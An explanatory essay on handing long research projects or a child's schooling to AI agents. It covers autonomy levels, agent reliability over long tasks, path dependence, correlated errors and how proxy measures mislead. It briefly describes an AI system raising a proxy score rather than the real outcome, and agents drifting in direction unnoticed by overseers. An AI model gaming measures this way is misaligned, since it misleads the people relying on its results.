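# Putting an AI in charge of long-running research or a child's education: what could happen, why it is hard to predict, and what oversight it needs

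## What does it mean to put an AI in charge of a research project or a child's education?

Putting an AI in charge of a research project or a child's education means letting it decide what happens next, over months or years. Analysing a data set for a laboratory is a task, but deciding which materials the laboratory studies this year and which it abandons is closer to a senior job. Similarly, an AI in charge of a child's education would decide what the child learns this spring, rather than just mark worksheets. In both cases, the results people care about arrive years after the decisions behind them, so whoever is in charge has to rely on early signs.

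### Terms

An *AI agent* is an AI system that uses tools and takes many steps on its own towards a goal that someone gave it. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) similarly defines an agent as software, built around one or more AI models, that works within an environment and acts on it. In a battery laboratory, an agent might read the night's test results, write code to analyse them and queue the next batch on the testing machine. In a school, it might mark a nine-year-old's fractions exercise, pick the next one and send the teacher a note.

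*Execution* is carrying out steps that someone else chose, such as coding an analysis that a chemist specified or marking an exercise that a teacher set. *Direction* is choosing what to pursue, what to drop, and when to change course or stop. The head of a laboratory is directing when she gives up on a family of materials after six months of disappointing results, and so is a teacher who keeps one pupil on fractions for another two weeks although the rest of the class has moved on to geometry.

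The *horizon* of a project is how long it runs before anyone can judge its result. The horizon is more than ten years for a car battery meant to last ten years, and about as long for a primary education. The *target outcome* is the result people care about, such as a battery that lasts or an adult who can work out whether a loan is a good deal. Nobody can inspect these outcomes in advance, so people use a *proxy measure*, which is something they can measure early instead. A chemist rapidly charges and drains a test cell 200 times and records how much capacity is left, and a teacher gives a quiz on Friday.

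*Feedback delay* is the time between a decision and the first reliable sign of whether it was right. If the chemist picks an additive that slowly corrodes the cell, the sign may come after the cell has sat on a shelf for three years. If the teacher moves a pupil on from fractions too soon, the sign may come when the pupil starts algebra. A long horizon does not always bring long feedback delays. A proof that a computer checks line by line can take months to write, but the computer catches each invalid step immediately.

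### A ladder of delegation

Four levels roughly describe how much someone has handed over to an AI. At the first, the AI answers questions. At the second, it carries out steps that a person has chosen. At the third, it chooses the steps towards a goal that a person has set. At the fourth, it also chooses the goals and when to stop. Two imaginary examples, a three-year battery project and a nine-year-old's year of mathematics, show what changes from one level to the next.

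At the lowest level, the chemist asks an AI which additives other groups have tried and gets a list with one false entry. She discovers the error when she looks up the paper or, at worst, when a test fails, and she loses a few days. The nine-year-old asks why a third is bigger than a quarter and gets a muddled explanation. The pupil is worse off than the chemist, because a child still learning fractions will struggle to tell a good explanation from a bad one. But the teacher still sets and reads the next day's work, and can correct the misunderstanding within the week.

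An AI can also carry out steps that a person has chosen. The chemist plans to test forty mixtures for 200 cycles each, and an agent runs the machine, cleans the data and draws the graphs. If the agent throws out the cells that failed early, as if they were faulty readings, that is a serious error. But anyone in the laboratory can compare the results with the chemist's plan and see that only thirty-four of the forty mixtures are there, and the raw data can be analysed again. In the classroom, the teacher picks the exercises and software marks them. If the software marks an unusual but correct method as wrong, a teacher who rereads a handful of answers will see the mistake and can change the marks.

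Checking gets harder once the AI chooses the steps. The head of the laboratory now sets only a goal, say 20 per cent more battery capacity after 200 cycles by December, and the agent chooses the mixtures, the tests and the lines of work to abandon. Suppose that in March it settles on a family of materials that does well under rapid cycling but degrades in storage. Each experiment may be flawless, but the head has no plan of her own to compare them with. She will notice the problem only if she asks why the agent dropped the other families, or if someone runs a slow test that the goal did not require. She can still change the goal or stop the agent, but she cannot recover the lost months, and she has no data on the materials the agent skipped.

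At this level, the school sets an end-of-year standard for the pupil, and the software picks the topics, the order and the pace. Suppose the software moves a child on from fractions after three good quizzes, which she passed by spotting a pattern in the questions. A teacher who only watches the screen will see steady progress and probably miss the gap, though sitting down with her and a sheet of paper could reveal it in ten minutes. Fixing the gap means teaching fractions again in time planned for something else.

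At the highest level of authority, the AI may conclude in the second year that batteries are unpromising, move the budget to another question and set its own test of success. The people best able to object are now outside the project, such as a funder who reads the accounts or a rival laboratory that fails to repeat a result, because perhaps nobody inside has followed the work closely enough. In a child's education, the AI decides what is worth learning and when she has learned enough. Her parents may notice that she is bored or unhappy, but she has no other schooling to compare hers with. Whoever has kept the authority to switch the system off can still do so. The laboratory can then return to its old question at some expense, but the child cannot get the year back.

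A capable AI system need not be highly autonomous. Feng and colleagues treat autonomy, the extent to which an agent is designed to act without its user, as a choice that developers make separately from how capable the agent is. They rank agents by the user's role, from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer, with the user having less control at each level. A user who is a collaborator can take over the agent's work at any moment, while a consultant may only be able to pause the agent, comment and ask for changes. They also think the operator and collaborator roles suit people who are building a skill, because someone who practises a language learns more than someone who lets an AI translate everything. The same reasoning applies to schools, which are meant to build pupils' skills.

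*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) divides autonomy in research into six levels. At two of them, people set the overall goal and the AI chooses the steps. In "closed-loop autonomy", people fix the question and the permitted experiments, and the system chooses among those experiments. Adam, a robot that King and colleagues described in the 2000s, worked this way. It formed hypotheses about yeast genes, then chose and ran the experiments to test them. In "research-programme autonomy", the system also frames subsidiary questions within a broad field, while people keep control of the high-level goals, resources, ethical limits and points of review. King adds that more autonomy does not necessarily mean better research, since a closed-loop system may make an important discovery and a fully open-ended one may produce trivial or incorrect work.

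### Where practice stands in late 2026

AI companies delegate much of their own research to agents, and some publish figures on it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, announced that the company had reached its goal from the previous autumn of creating an "automated research intern". OpenAI uses the term for a system that does "well-defined research tasks" under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. In terms of the ladder, people choose the tasks and the agent carries them out, though it has to choose many of the small steps within such long tasks.

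By mid-August, agents in OpenAI's research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, they had run for fewer hours in total than people worked. The ratio measures only running time, so an agent that runs all night on a bad idea adds as much to it as one that runs all night and finds something.

OpenAI sorted the agents' output into six phases of AI research defined by Epoch AI, a research organisation. The first phase is deciding what to work on, what to continue and where to put resources. This high-level planning made up only "a minimal fraction" of the output, though OpenAI gives no number. That fraction is measured in tokens, the fragments of words that a language model produces. A decision to drop a line of research takes one sentence, while the code to pursue it takes thousands of lines, so the agents could have more influence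 over the direction of research than the small share of planning tokens suggests. OpenAI states separately that people still set the priorities, choose which ideas and results to follow up, and decide when to expand, halt or release a system.

People also step in often. Over the preceding six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. These figures come from an AI classifier and leave out tasks with unclear outcomes. Even so, they are a reason for caution about long projects, because a three-year project contains several hundred working days and agents commonly needed help to get through a single day's work.

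OpenAI's next goal is to build an "automated AI researcher" by March 2028. The company describes it as a system that works under human supervision to advance deep learning and alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. If the supervision is real, the AI would still be choosing steps towards goals that people set, but across a much wider field.

Execution has improved quickly since. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), a summary of OpenAI's November update, agents completed 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour tasks without help in October, up from 23 per cent in March. On four-to-eight-hour tasks, the rate rose from 13 to 35 per cent. The mix of tasks changed over the same months, so researchers may simply have become better at choosing what to delegate. In interviews, they still criticised the agents' research judgment, which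 direction requires. But they also said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped to generate key insights behind the training of GPT-6.2 Astra. For its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, they had credited people with the ideas they were asked about. So agents have begun to supply some of the ideas, even where people decide which to follow.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, proposed a different measure in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. It rates each kind of research and development work on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Claude "led" 26 per cent of the work in August 2026, up from under 1 per cent in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt while people supervise. None of the work Anthropic measured was fully autonomous, as the Chinese technology outlet IT之家 reported in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*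 (2026). Claude models supplied many of the ratings, so the 26 per cent is best treated as rough.

An average like this hides a lot of variation between kinds of work. *ZGCM-1* (2026), which describes an open AI model for mathematics and search, rates the team's own use of AI on a five-level scale. Running experiments and deploying the model reached level four, where the AI plans and iterates by itself within objectives that people set. The AI had the least freedom in designing the model's architecture and learning algorithms, the choices that shaped everything else. That work was at level two, where the AI follows a workflow set by people.

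Most academic scientists delegate less to AI. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed over half a million messages to ChatGPT from 1,819 scientists and found that reading and writing accounted for more than half of the average scientist's use. All three authors have ties to OpenAI. They also found that scientists who are exploring research directions often ask the AI to propose what to investigate. The scientists still make the choice, but an AI that only answers questions can influence the direction of research this way without anyone having decided to delegate it.

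No AI system has reached the highest level of control over research. King observes that present systems work mostly in fields people chose for them and rarely decide which scientific problems are important. The closest examples of an AI-run school are places like Alpha School, an American private school network where software directs academic lessons for part of the day and adults remain responsible for the children.

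No AI yet has sole charge of a multi-year research programme or a child's whole education. The evidence comes from shorter or partial cases, such as a ten-week research run, trials of AI tutors, and schools where software controls some lessons and adults control the rest. Any hopeful or alarming claim about what years of AI direction would do is an extrapolation from these cases.

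## Why is it hard to predict where years of AI direction will lead?

Short cases are a poor guide to where years of AI direction will lead because small errors accumulate over thousands of steps, early choices rule out later ones, and even very detailed records are little help in predicting how one person's life will go. People who run laboratories and schools face the same difficulties, but a single AI system can direct thousands of projects or pupils at once, and it may err in the same direction in all of them.

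### How small errors add up

Suppose an agent in the battery laboratory gets each step wrong with probability e, and one wrong step ruins the project. The chance that n steps all succeed is (1 − e)ⁿ. An agent that is 99.9 per cent reliable at each step (e = 0.001) completes 1,000 steps without an error about 37 per cent of the time. If the agent, or someone who checks its work, catches and repairs nine errors in ten, the effective error rate falls to 0.0001 and the chance of success rises to about 90 per cent.

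| Reliability per step | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 0.004% | practically 0 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 99.9%, with nine errors in ten repaired | 99% | 90% | 37% |

Repairing nine errors in ten lets a project run ten times as long at the same risk. A forecast therefore depends heavily on the repair rate, which is hard to know in advance because it differs so much between kinds of error. Faulty code often crashes within seconds. A mislabelled batch of cells may be noticed only after a month, and a decision to drop a good material may never be recognised as a mistake.

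The formula also treats every unrepaired error as fatal, although most projects survive most of their mistakes. It treats errors as independent too, but one wrong assumption about how to read the testing machine can spoil hundreds of results.

Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) applied similar reasoning to data from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR gives agents tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and estimates how long a human expert needs for each. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50 per cent "time horizon" as the length of task, in human working time, at which the agent is expected to succeed half the time. This measures task difficulty and is different from a project's horizon.

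Ord's model assumes that an agent runs a constant risk of failure for every minute a task would take a human, so its success rate falls exponentially as tasks get longer. If h is the agent's 50 per cent time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, its chance of completing a task of length t is 2^(−t/h). An agent with a one-hour horizon completes half of one-hour tasks, a quarter of two-hour tasks and about 6 per cent of four-hour tasks. This would explain why an agent that can do one day's work may fail to do two days' work in a row.

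Under this model, an agent is highly reliable only on tasks much shorter than its half-life, h, which is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The length of task it can complete with probability p is h × ln(p)/ln(0.5). That is about a third of the half-life for 80 per cent success, a seventieth for 99 per cent and a seven-hundredth for 99.9 per cent. An agent with a half-life of 40 hours would be 99 per cent reliable only on tasks of up to about 35 minutes.

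The early data fitted the model fairly well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best AI system at the time, had a horizon of 59 minutes at 50 per cent success and 15 minutes at 80 per cent. That is a ratio of 0.25, compared with the 0.32 the model predicts. Ord took the fit as a hint that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents were bad at recovering from earlier mistakes.

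Later data fit the constant-risk model less well. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, gives GPT-5's horizons as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 per cent success and 25 minutes at 80 per cent. Constant risk would have put the second figure at 44 minutes. OpenAI's October figures also depart from the model. Under constant risk, doubling a task's length squares the success rate, so a rate of 46 per cent on two-to-four-hour tasks implies about 21 per cent on four-to-eight-hour tasks. The agents succeeded on 35 per cent of those longer tasks.

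In both results, the risk of failure appears to fall during a task, perhaps because an agent that gets through the first hour without failing has understood the problem. In February 2026 Ord changed position and concluded that agents' failure rates "systematically decline as the task goes on". If so, long projects would be safer than the half-life model implies.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, argues that these curves cannot establish that risk falls during a task, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same pattern. If an agent starts with equal numbers of each, and every hour fails 10 per cent of the remaining easy tasks and 50 per cent of the remaining hard ones, it fails 30 per cent of all tasks in the first hour. Most of those are hard, so the remaining tasks are mostly easy, and in the second hour it fails only 24 per cent of them. The overall risk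 falls although the risk within each task stays constant. Zhao proves that the curves are compatible even with a risk that rises within every task.

METR's data contain such a mixture. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, close to GPT-5's horizon, the agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Zhao tested whether making a task longer affects a model's accuracy on the early steps. A small open model, Qwen3-8B, worked through 100 chains of simple arithmetic in which each result feeds into the next. Each chain had a 24-step version and a 48-step version that began with the same 24 steps, and the model attempted each version eight times. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 attempts at the short version, but in only 573 of 800 attempts at the long version. With a second model, gpt-oss-20b, and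 chains twice as long, the success rate on the shared steps was 31.5 percentage points lower in the long version. The largest part of the effect came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt.

These are small models doing artificial sums, so the size of the effect may not carry over to research agents. But the experiment shows that a step an agent handles well in a short task can become less reliable in a long one, which makes it harder to extrapolate from short tests. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the correct value at step 24 and set steps 25 to 48 as a fresh task, the error rate dropped back to its short-task level. Similar restarts might help in a long project, provided somebody can tell whether the intermediate result is right.

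*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in METR's latest update, from November, the best models complete tasks that take people about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Two simple extrapolations from these figures give very different results for a three-year project, which contains about 6,000 working hours. If an agent has a 50 per cent chance of getting through each 40 hours of work, its chance of completing all 150 such periods is effectively zero. But if the doubling continued, the length of task that agents complete half the time would reach 6,000 hours in about 26 months. The first calculation assumes that agents can't repair errors along the way, and the second extends the trend far beyond any task that METR has timed.

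The underlying measurements are also rough. In March, Cotra (2026) put Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but within weeks thought that forecast much too conservative. The trend is more certain than the individual horizons. In ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation of the analysis, while a systematic error in the human completion times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

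An extra hour of human time also doesn't always add the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that difficulty for AIs barely rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take 30, but climbs steadily beyond that. Increasing task length from 30 minutes to 5 hours therefore adds much more difficulty than increasing it from 3 minutes to 30, although both are tenfold increases.

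Real work appears to be even harder. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from METR's benchmark with internal data from OpenAI and Google. At 80 per cent success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 and 41 times as long as the companies' own, respectively. Almost all of these figures describe execution. METR added a few tasks that require judgment, such as designing a new test for AI systems, but its staff found none of the AI-designed tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). There is no comparable curve for choosing a research direction, the part of the work that matters most over three years.

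### How early choices close off later ones

The error formula gives every step equal weight, but one wrong choice in the first month can do more damage than a hundred in the last. This is because early choices shape which later ones remain open, which is called *path dependence*. It could occur in the battery laboratory, or for a pupil whose software decides which mathematics course she takes.

```
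LABORATORY
Year 1: buy equipment for one type of cell
├── Sodium-ion
│     Year 2: work on cost, or on life in storage
└── Solid-state
      Year 2: work on ceramics, or on polymers

PUPIL
Age 11: choose a mathematics course
├── Faster course (algebra at 12)
│     Age 16: advanced mathematics, or not
│       ├── Yes: engineering or history at 18
│       └── No:  history at 18
└── Slower course (algebra at 14)
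      Age 16: no advanced mathematics
        └── History at 18
```

Suppose the agent picks sodium because those cells did slightly better in a two-week test. With a little more noise in the readings, it would have picked solid-state. A year later the laboratory owns sodium equipment, its staff have learned to use it, and all its new data are about sodium. If the agent compares the two options again, sodium will look like the safer choice because nobody has spent that year improving solid-state, even if solid-state would have been better. A three-year programme with one two-way decision every three months has 4,096 possible courses, and the first decision removes half of them.

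An equally small event can change the course of the pupil's education. At eleven, she takes a placement test with a cold and scores 68, two marks below the threshold. The slower course suits that score, and she does well in it. At sixteen, she becomes interested in bridges and discovers that she lacks the mathematics to study engineering. Catching up would take an extra year, and she may well decide that engineering is not for people like her.

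Predicting the outcome in either case requires knowing which option the agent will choose when two seem almost equally good. Slow feedback makes this harder, because the first clear sign that the choice was wrong may come when switching to the other option is no longer practical. Knowing the agent well doesn't help much, because two laboratories could give the same agent the same goal, see slightly different readings in the first month, and end up in different fields.

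The AI researchers Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman argue in *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* (2015) that people rarely reach major discoveries by aiming at them. A major discovery depends on a chain of earlier ones, which they call stepping stones, and these usually look nothing like the final result. Early computers ran on vacuum tubes, which engineers had developed for radio and telephones. Someone in 1900 who wanted a computer and funded only work that looked like progress towards one would have had no reason to fund vacuum tubes.

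Some evidence comes from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by selecting the ones they liked and letting the software vary them. One visitor's picture of a car descended from a picture of an alien's face, whose eyes became the wheels. A visitor who had set out to breed a car would have discarded the face. Researchers also ran simulated robots through a maze in which the direct route led into dead ends. The robots usually got stuck when the program selected them for getting closer to the exit, but usually found the way out when it selected them only for doing something new.

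The argument is limited because histories of discovery include the detours that led somewhere and leave out the many that led nowhere, which makes exploring without a fixed goal look more productive than it is. Stanley and Lehman also accept that aiming works for modest goals, such as getting 5 per cent more capacity from a familiar material. Still, the argument suggests a trade-off for long-running AI direction. An agent with a fixed target of 20 per cent more capacity will drop results that do not help meet the target, so its work should be fairly predictable but may miss a bigger discovery. An agent free to follow whatever looks interesting has a better chance of a major discovery, but nobody can say in advance what it will be.

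### How little a detailed record reveals about one life

A school that puts software in charge of a child's education is relying on a prediction about how the child will turn out years later. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes the Fragile Families Challenge, the best-known test of whether anyone can predict such outcomes.

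The Challenge used data from a study that has followed several thousand American families since their children were born, around 2000. By the time the children were nine, researchers had interviewed parents, tested the children and visited homes, collecting 12,942 variables on 4,242 families. The organisers asked teams to predict six outcomes at age 15: the child's school grades, the child's "grit" (perseverance), whether the household had been evicted, whether it was short of necessities, whether the main caregiver had lost a job, and whether the caregiver had taken part in job training. Teams could train their models on the age-15 outcomes of about half the families. The organisers held back other families' outcomes to score the predictions.

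Some 457 researchers applied, many of them in teams, and 160 teams submitted valid predictions. They could use any method, including the machine-learning techniques of the time. On a scale where 0 is no better than guessing the average for every family and 1 is perfect, the best predictions scored about 0.2 for grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. These predictions were only slightly better than those of a simple statistical model with four predictors.

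Salganik and colleagues also found that the errors depended strongly on which family a team was predicting and only weakly on the method, so different teams tended to be wrong about the same children. Almost all of them failed to predict that a boy who had struggled at nine would do very well at fifteen.

An AI-run school might predict better than the Challenge teams did, because it would see a child's work every day, while the study relied on occasional interviews and tests. Today's models are also far stronger than those in the Challenge, whose few thousand families were a small sample for machine learning. But the teams only had to predict six years ahead, and some of the six outcomes depend on things no school observes, such as whether a parent's employer closes. Software that directs a child's lessons also changes the childhood it predicts, so records of children in ordinary schools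 become a less reliable guide.

The Challenge undermines any confident claim that a particular nine-year-old, given a particular sequence of lessons, will become a particular kind of adult. Teachers still do useful work all the time without forecasting each child's life. And a school system that can't predict which pupils will thrive may still have a good idea of how 10,000 of them will do on average, as long as the surprises are unrelated and cancel out.

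### People are unpredictable too, but they make different mistakes

The same difficulties arise when people are in charge. The children in the Challenge grew up with human parents and teachers. The discoveries that Stanley and Lehman describe surprised the people who made them. In METR's data, human experts succeeded on only about half of the tasks that take an hour and a half. Handing one project to an AI may be only slightly less predictable than handing it to one person.

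The comparison changes when one system directs many projects or pupils. Let s be the typical size of the error in one pupil's education, measured as a standard deviation, and let N be the number of pupils. Let r be the correlation between the errors of any two pupils: 0 if they have nothing to do with each other, 1 if they are identical. The variance of the average result is then

s² [ r + (1 − r)/N ]

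The formula comes from the variance of the summed errors, which consists of N individual variances of s² and N(N − 1) pairwise terms of r × s². Averaging divides this total by N². As N grows, the part due to individual pupils shrinks towards zero, but the shared part, r × s², stays the same.

With 10,000 pupils and independent errors, the standard deviation of the average is 0.01s. If the correlation r is only 0.1, it is about 0.32s, some thirty times larger. If s is six months of schoolwork, the pupils' average level would typically be within about two days of the expected level with independent errors, but almost two months off with a correlation of 0.1. The average would then vary as much as it would for about ten pupils with independent errors, and adding more pupils would hardly reduce that variation.

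Now suppose 400 human teachers have 25 pupils each. A teacher with a poor grasp of fractions will affect the whole class, so assume that errors have a correlation of 0.1 within a class and none between classes. The standard deviation of the average is then about 0.018s, or roughly three days of schoolwork. Some teachers rush fractions and others dwell on them too long, and these differences mostly cancel out across 400 classes.

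Real schools are less independent than that. Teachers share textbooks, exams and training, and a ministry that adopts a bad method of teaching reading can harm a whole generation even without AI. If these influences produce a correlation of 0.01 across all pupils, the standard deviation is already 0.10s. The added risk from AI therefore depends on how much more similar the mistakes become when copies of one model make the decisions.

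Nobody has measured r for AI-directed schooling, but copies of a model tend to succeed and fail together. Zhao reports that when METR ran an agent several times on the same task, Nguyen and Fithian found that all the runs ended the same way 83 per cent of the time, compared with about 60 per cent if the runs had been independent. Some of this agreement arises because some tasks are too hard for any agent or person. Still, a second copy of the same model is a weak check on the first. Using models from different companies should lower r, but perhaps not by much, because the teams in the Fragile Families Challenge used many different methods and still misjudged the same families.

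Correlation widens the range of possible results without making the expected result worse, and an AI might well teach better on average. Suppose its expected advantage over human teachers is 0.2s, a little over one month of schoolwork in the example. If errors were independent, a group of 10,000 pupils would almost certainly do better on average than with human teachers. With r at 0.1 and errors that follow a bell curve, there is about a one-in-four chance that the group does worse. The odds still favour a government that adopts such a system everywhere, but it would have no other results to offset a bad one.

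Research laboratories disagree about which materials are promising, so when one abandons a good material, a rival often keeps working on it. If the same AI agent directs all of them, one misleading short test could lead every laboratory to drop the material in the same year. The field would then have no rival results that might expose the mistake.

AI direction also has an advantage here, because its decisions are much easier to study than a person's. A school can log the information the software had when it moved a pupil on from fractions, the alternatives it considered and what it chose. The school can then rerun that decision a hundred times, changing one detail at a time, to find out whether it depended on a single lucky quiz. METR routinely runs each of its tasks six times. A teacher can't make the same decision again without remembering how it turned out.

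Schools and laboratories can also test AI systems by randomly assigning people to use different ones. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a small pilot that randomly assigned participants to one of two Claude models, Fable 5 or Opus 4.6, and gave each participant eight hours to make the same program run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. Because the assignment was random, the difference is unlikely to come from one group having better programmers, although this could still happen by chance in a small pilot.

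A lottery is well suited to finding shared errors. If a school system assigns 5,000 pupils at random to the AI and 5,000 to human teachers, the difference between the two averages has a chance error of about 0.02s, so a shared mistake of 0.32s would stand out. Comparing two versions of the same AI would be less informative, because a flaw common to both would cancel out.

Even with a log or a lottery, the target outcome takes years to observe. A laboratory needs only an afternoon to rerun the decision to drop a material, but it needs years of work to learn what the material would have become. With a lottery among nine-year-olds, researchers must wait about sixteen years to see how the children are doing at 25. Cotra notes that Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after its predecessor. At that pace, the school would have replaced the system dozens of times before the results arrived.

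## Why can early results mislead whoever is watching?

Early results can mislead because a proxy measure can improve while the outcome it stands for stays the same or gets worse. Sometimes the cause is chance, as when an agent picks the battery mixture that had the luckiest test. Sometimes a decision improves the measure without improving the outcome, as when a drug steadies a patient's heartbeat but doesn't keep the patient alive. And sometimes a person or an AI system tries to raise the measure instead of improving the outcome. Long feedback delays make these errors harder to correct, because dozens of good scores can arrive before the first sign of trouble.

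### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart gave the best-known warning about proxy measures. In the early 1970s, central banks began setting targets for the quantity of money to control inflation. Each bank tended to choose the measure of money that had followed national income most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships between money and income had broken down, and the breakdown seemed worst for the measures the banks had targeted.

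At a conference in Sydney that July, Goodhart said that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it "for control purposes". The Reserve Bank of Australia published the paper, *Problems of Monetary Management*, in 1976. *Goodhart's law* is best known in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

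The law is only a rule of thumb. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart calls it a "humorous, throwaway line" that rested on limited observation. Some measures keep working as targets for decades, so it helps to know how the others fail. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes several mechanisms. This matters in practice because a check that exposes one of them can miss another.

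### When the best score is partly luck

Suppose the agent in the battery laboratory puts 500 mixtures through a two-week test and picks the winner. The best of 500 typically scores about 3 standard deviations above the average. If the test score and the battery's eventual life have a correlation of ρ, and both follow bell curves, the expected life of a mixture that scores m standard deviations above average is

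ρ × m

standard deviations above average. With a correlation of 0.6, the winner's expected life is 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 standard deviations above average. A mixture can reach the top of the list by being good or by being lucky, and the one at the very top has usually been both.

Individual mixtures vary around that 1.8 with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.6²) = 0.8. The winner therefore has about a one-in-fifteen chance of being at least as good as it scored, and about a one-in-eighty chance of being worse than average.

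Manheim and Garrabrant point out that this effect is unavoidable with any inexact measure. It is fairly benign, since the agent has still found a mixture well above average and had no better way to choose. The harm comes from believing the score, because a laboratory that expects 3 and gets 1.8 may already have closed a slower line of work that would have done better. An agent that keeps every change that raises a score and discards the rest makes the same kind of selection at each step, so the gains recorded in its log will tend to be larger than its real progress.

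Software that lets a pupil move on as soon as she passes a quiz also lets through some pupils who were just lucky. A pupil who hasn't understood fractions but has a 20 per cent chance of passing any one quiz has a 67 per cent chance of passing at least one of five.

Repeating the test helps when the problem is random noise. If noise is the only reason the correlation is as low as 0.6, averaging four independent tests raises it to about 0.83, and a mixture whose average score is 3 standard deviations above the mean has an expected life 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. But if the correlation is low because a two-week test cannot detect slow corrosion, all four tests will miss it.

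The calculation also assumes that the usual relationship holds for extreme scores. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed to measure. Similarly, a mixture with an exceptional score may have an unusual chemistry that makes the two-week test a poor guide.

### When the measure improves and people die

People who have many extra, early heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, or CAST, tested whether drugs that suppress these beats also prevent deaths. According to *Preliminary report* (1989), the researchers first tried the drugs on 2,309 patients. The drugs suppressed the extra beats in 1,727. The researchers randomly assigned only those patients to a drug or a placebo, so the drugs had already worked on everyone they compared, as judged by the proxy measure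 of extra beats.

Over an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide died (7.7 per cent), compared with 22 of the 725 on the matching placebos (3.0 per cent). The researchers stopped that part of the trial.

```
What doctors hoped:
  drug → fewer extra beats → fewer deaths

What the trial found:
  drug → fewer extra beats
  drug → more deaths (mechanism unknown)
```

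A doctor without a placebo group would have had little chance of noticing the extra deaths, because the patients' heartbeats were steadier and more than nine in ten of them were still alive at the end. The doctor would not have seen a warning in milder symptoms either, because the later analysis, *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1991), found no difference between the groups in fainting, angina or heart failure. The analysis could not explain the extra deaths.

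The finding applies to two drugs, given after a heart attack to patients whose extra beats caused few or no symptoms. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a 2026 review, argues that doctors later applied it too broadly, to people with other heart conditions. But for the patients in the trial, the extra beats were an accurate predictor of death and a bad target for treatment, because removing them did not remove the danger.

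### When good grades come before worse ones

Education has a similar case, with weaker evidence. Carrell and West (2010), in *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, studied 10,534 students at the US Air Force Academy between 2000 and 2007. The academy randomly assigns students to professors in its core courses, so good students can't seek out good professors. All introductory calculus professors use the same syllabus and exams. One professor marks question 1 for every student and another marks question 2, so a lenient marker can't favour her own class.

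All the students must take further courses in mathematics, physics and engineering, so Carrell and West could measure each calculus professor both by how the students did in calculus and by how they did in the courses that built on it.

The professors who ranked high for their students' calculus results tended to rank low for their students' later results, with a correlation of −0.68 between the two rankings. The professor who ranked last for later results was seventh for calculus results and sixth in student evaluations. Students of professors with more than three years' experience did worse in calculus but better afterwards. Students also gave higher ratings to the professors who raised their current grades.

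The correlation of −0.68 makes the conflict seem more certain than it is, because it compares estimates for individual professors. The statistical model's direct estimates of the underlying effects imply a correlation of only about −0.15, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The effects are also small. A professor one standard deviation better than average raised students' results by about 5 per cent of a standard deviation on either measure. The results for experienced professors are stronger evidence of a conflict, since both differences are statistically significant. At the least, good results in calculus were not evidence that a professor had prepared students well for later courses.

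Carrell and West can only speculate about the reason. Professors see the exam in advance, and the less experienced ones may teach more closely to it. Students who find calculus easy may work less hard afterwards, or students with a disappointing grade may work harder to make up for it. Whatever the reason, software that chose teaching methods by their end-of-term results could settle on the methods of professors whose students do worse in later courses.

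A test can also be accurate and still leave out much of what a teacher does. Jackson (2018), in *What Do Test Scores Miss?*, compared ninth-grade teachers' effects on test scores with their effects on absences, suspensions, course grades and whether pupils had to repeat the year. The two were only weakly correlated. Effects on behaviour better predicted whether pupils would finish high school, and using both more than doubled the variation in teachers' long-term impact that Jackson could predict.

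Education Next's *Teachers’ impact on student behavior matters more for long-term academic success* reports that, compared with an average teacher, one who is better than 85 per cent of colleagues at raising test scores increases a pupil's chance of graduating on time by 0.12 percentage points. A teacher who is equally good at improving behaviour increases it by 1.46 points.

The best proxy depends on the outcome. *The Effects of Teacher Quality*, which used records from North Carolina's public schools, found that teachers' effects on test scores were correlated with college attendance but unrelated to whether pupils were later arrested. Teachers who reduced suspensions and improved school attendance did reduce later arrests.

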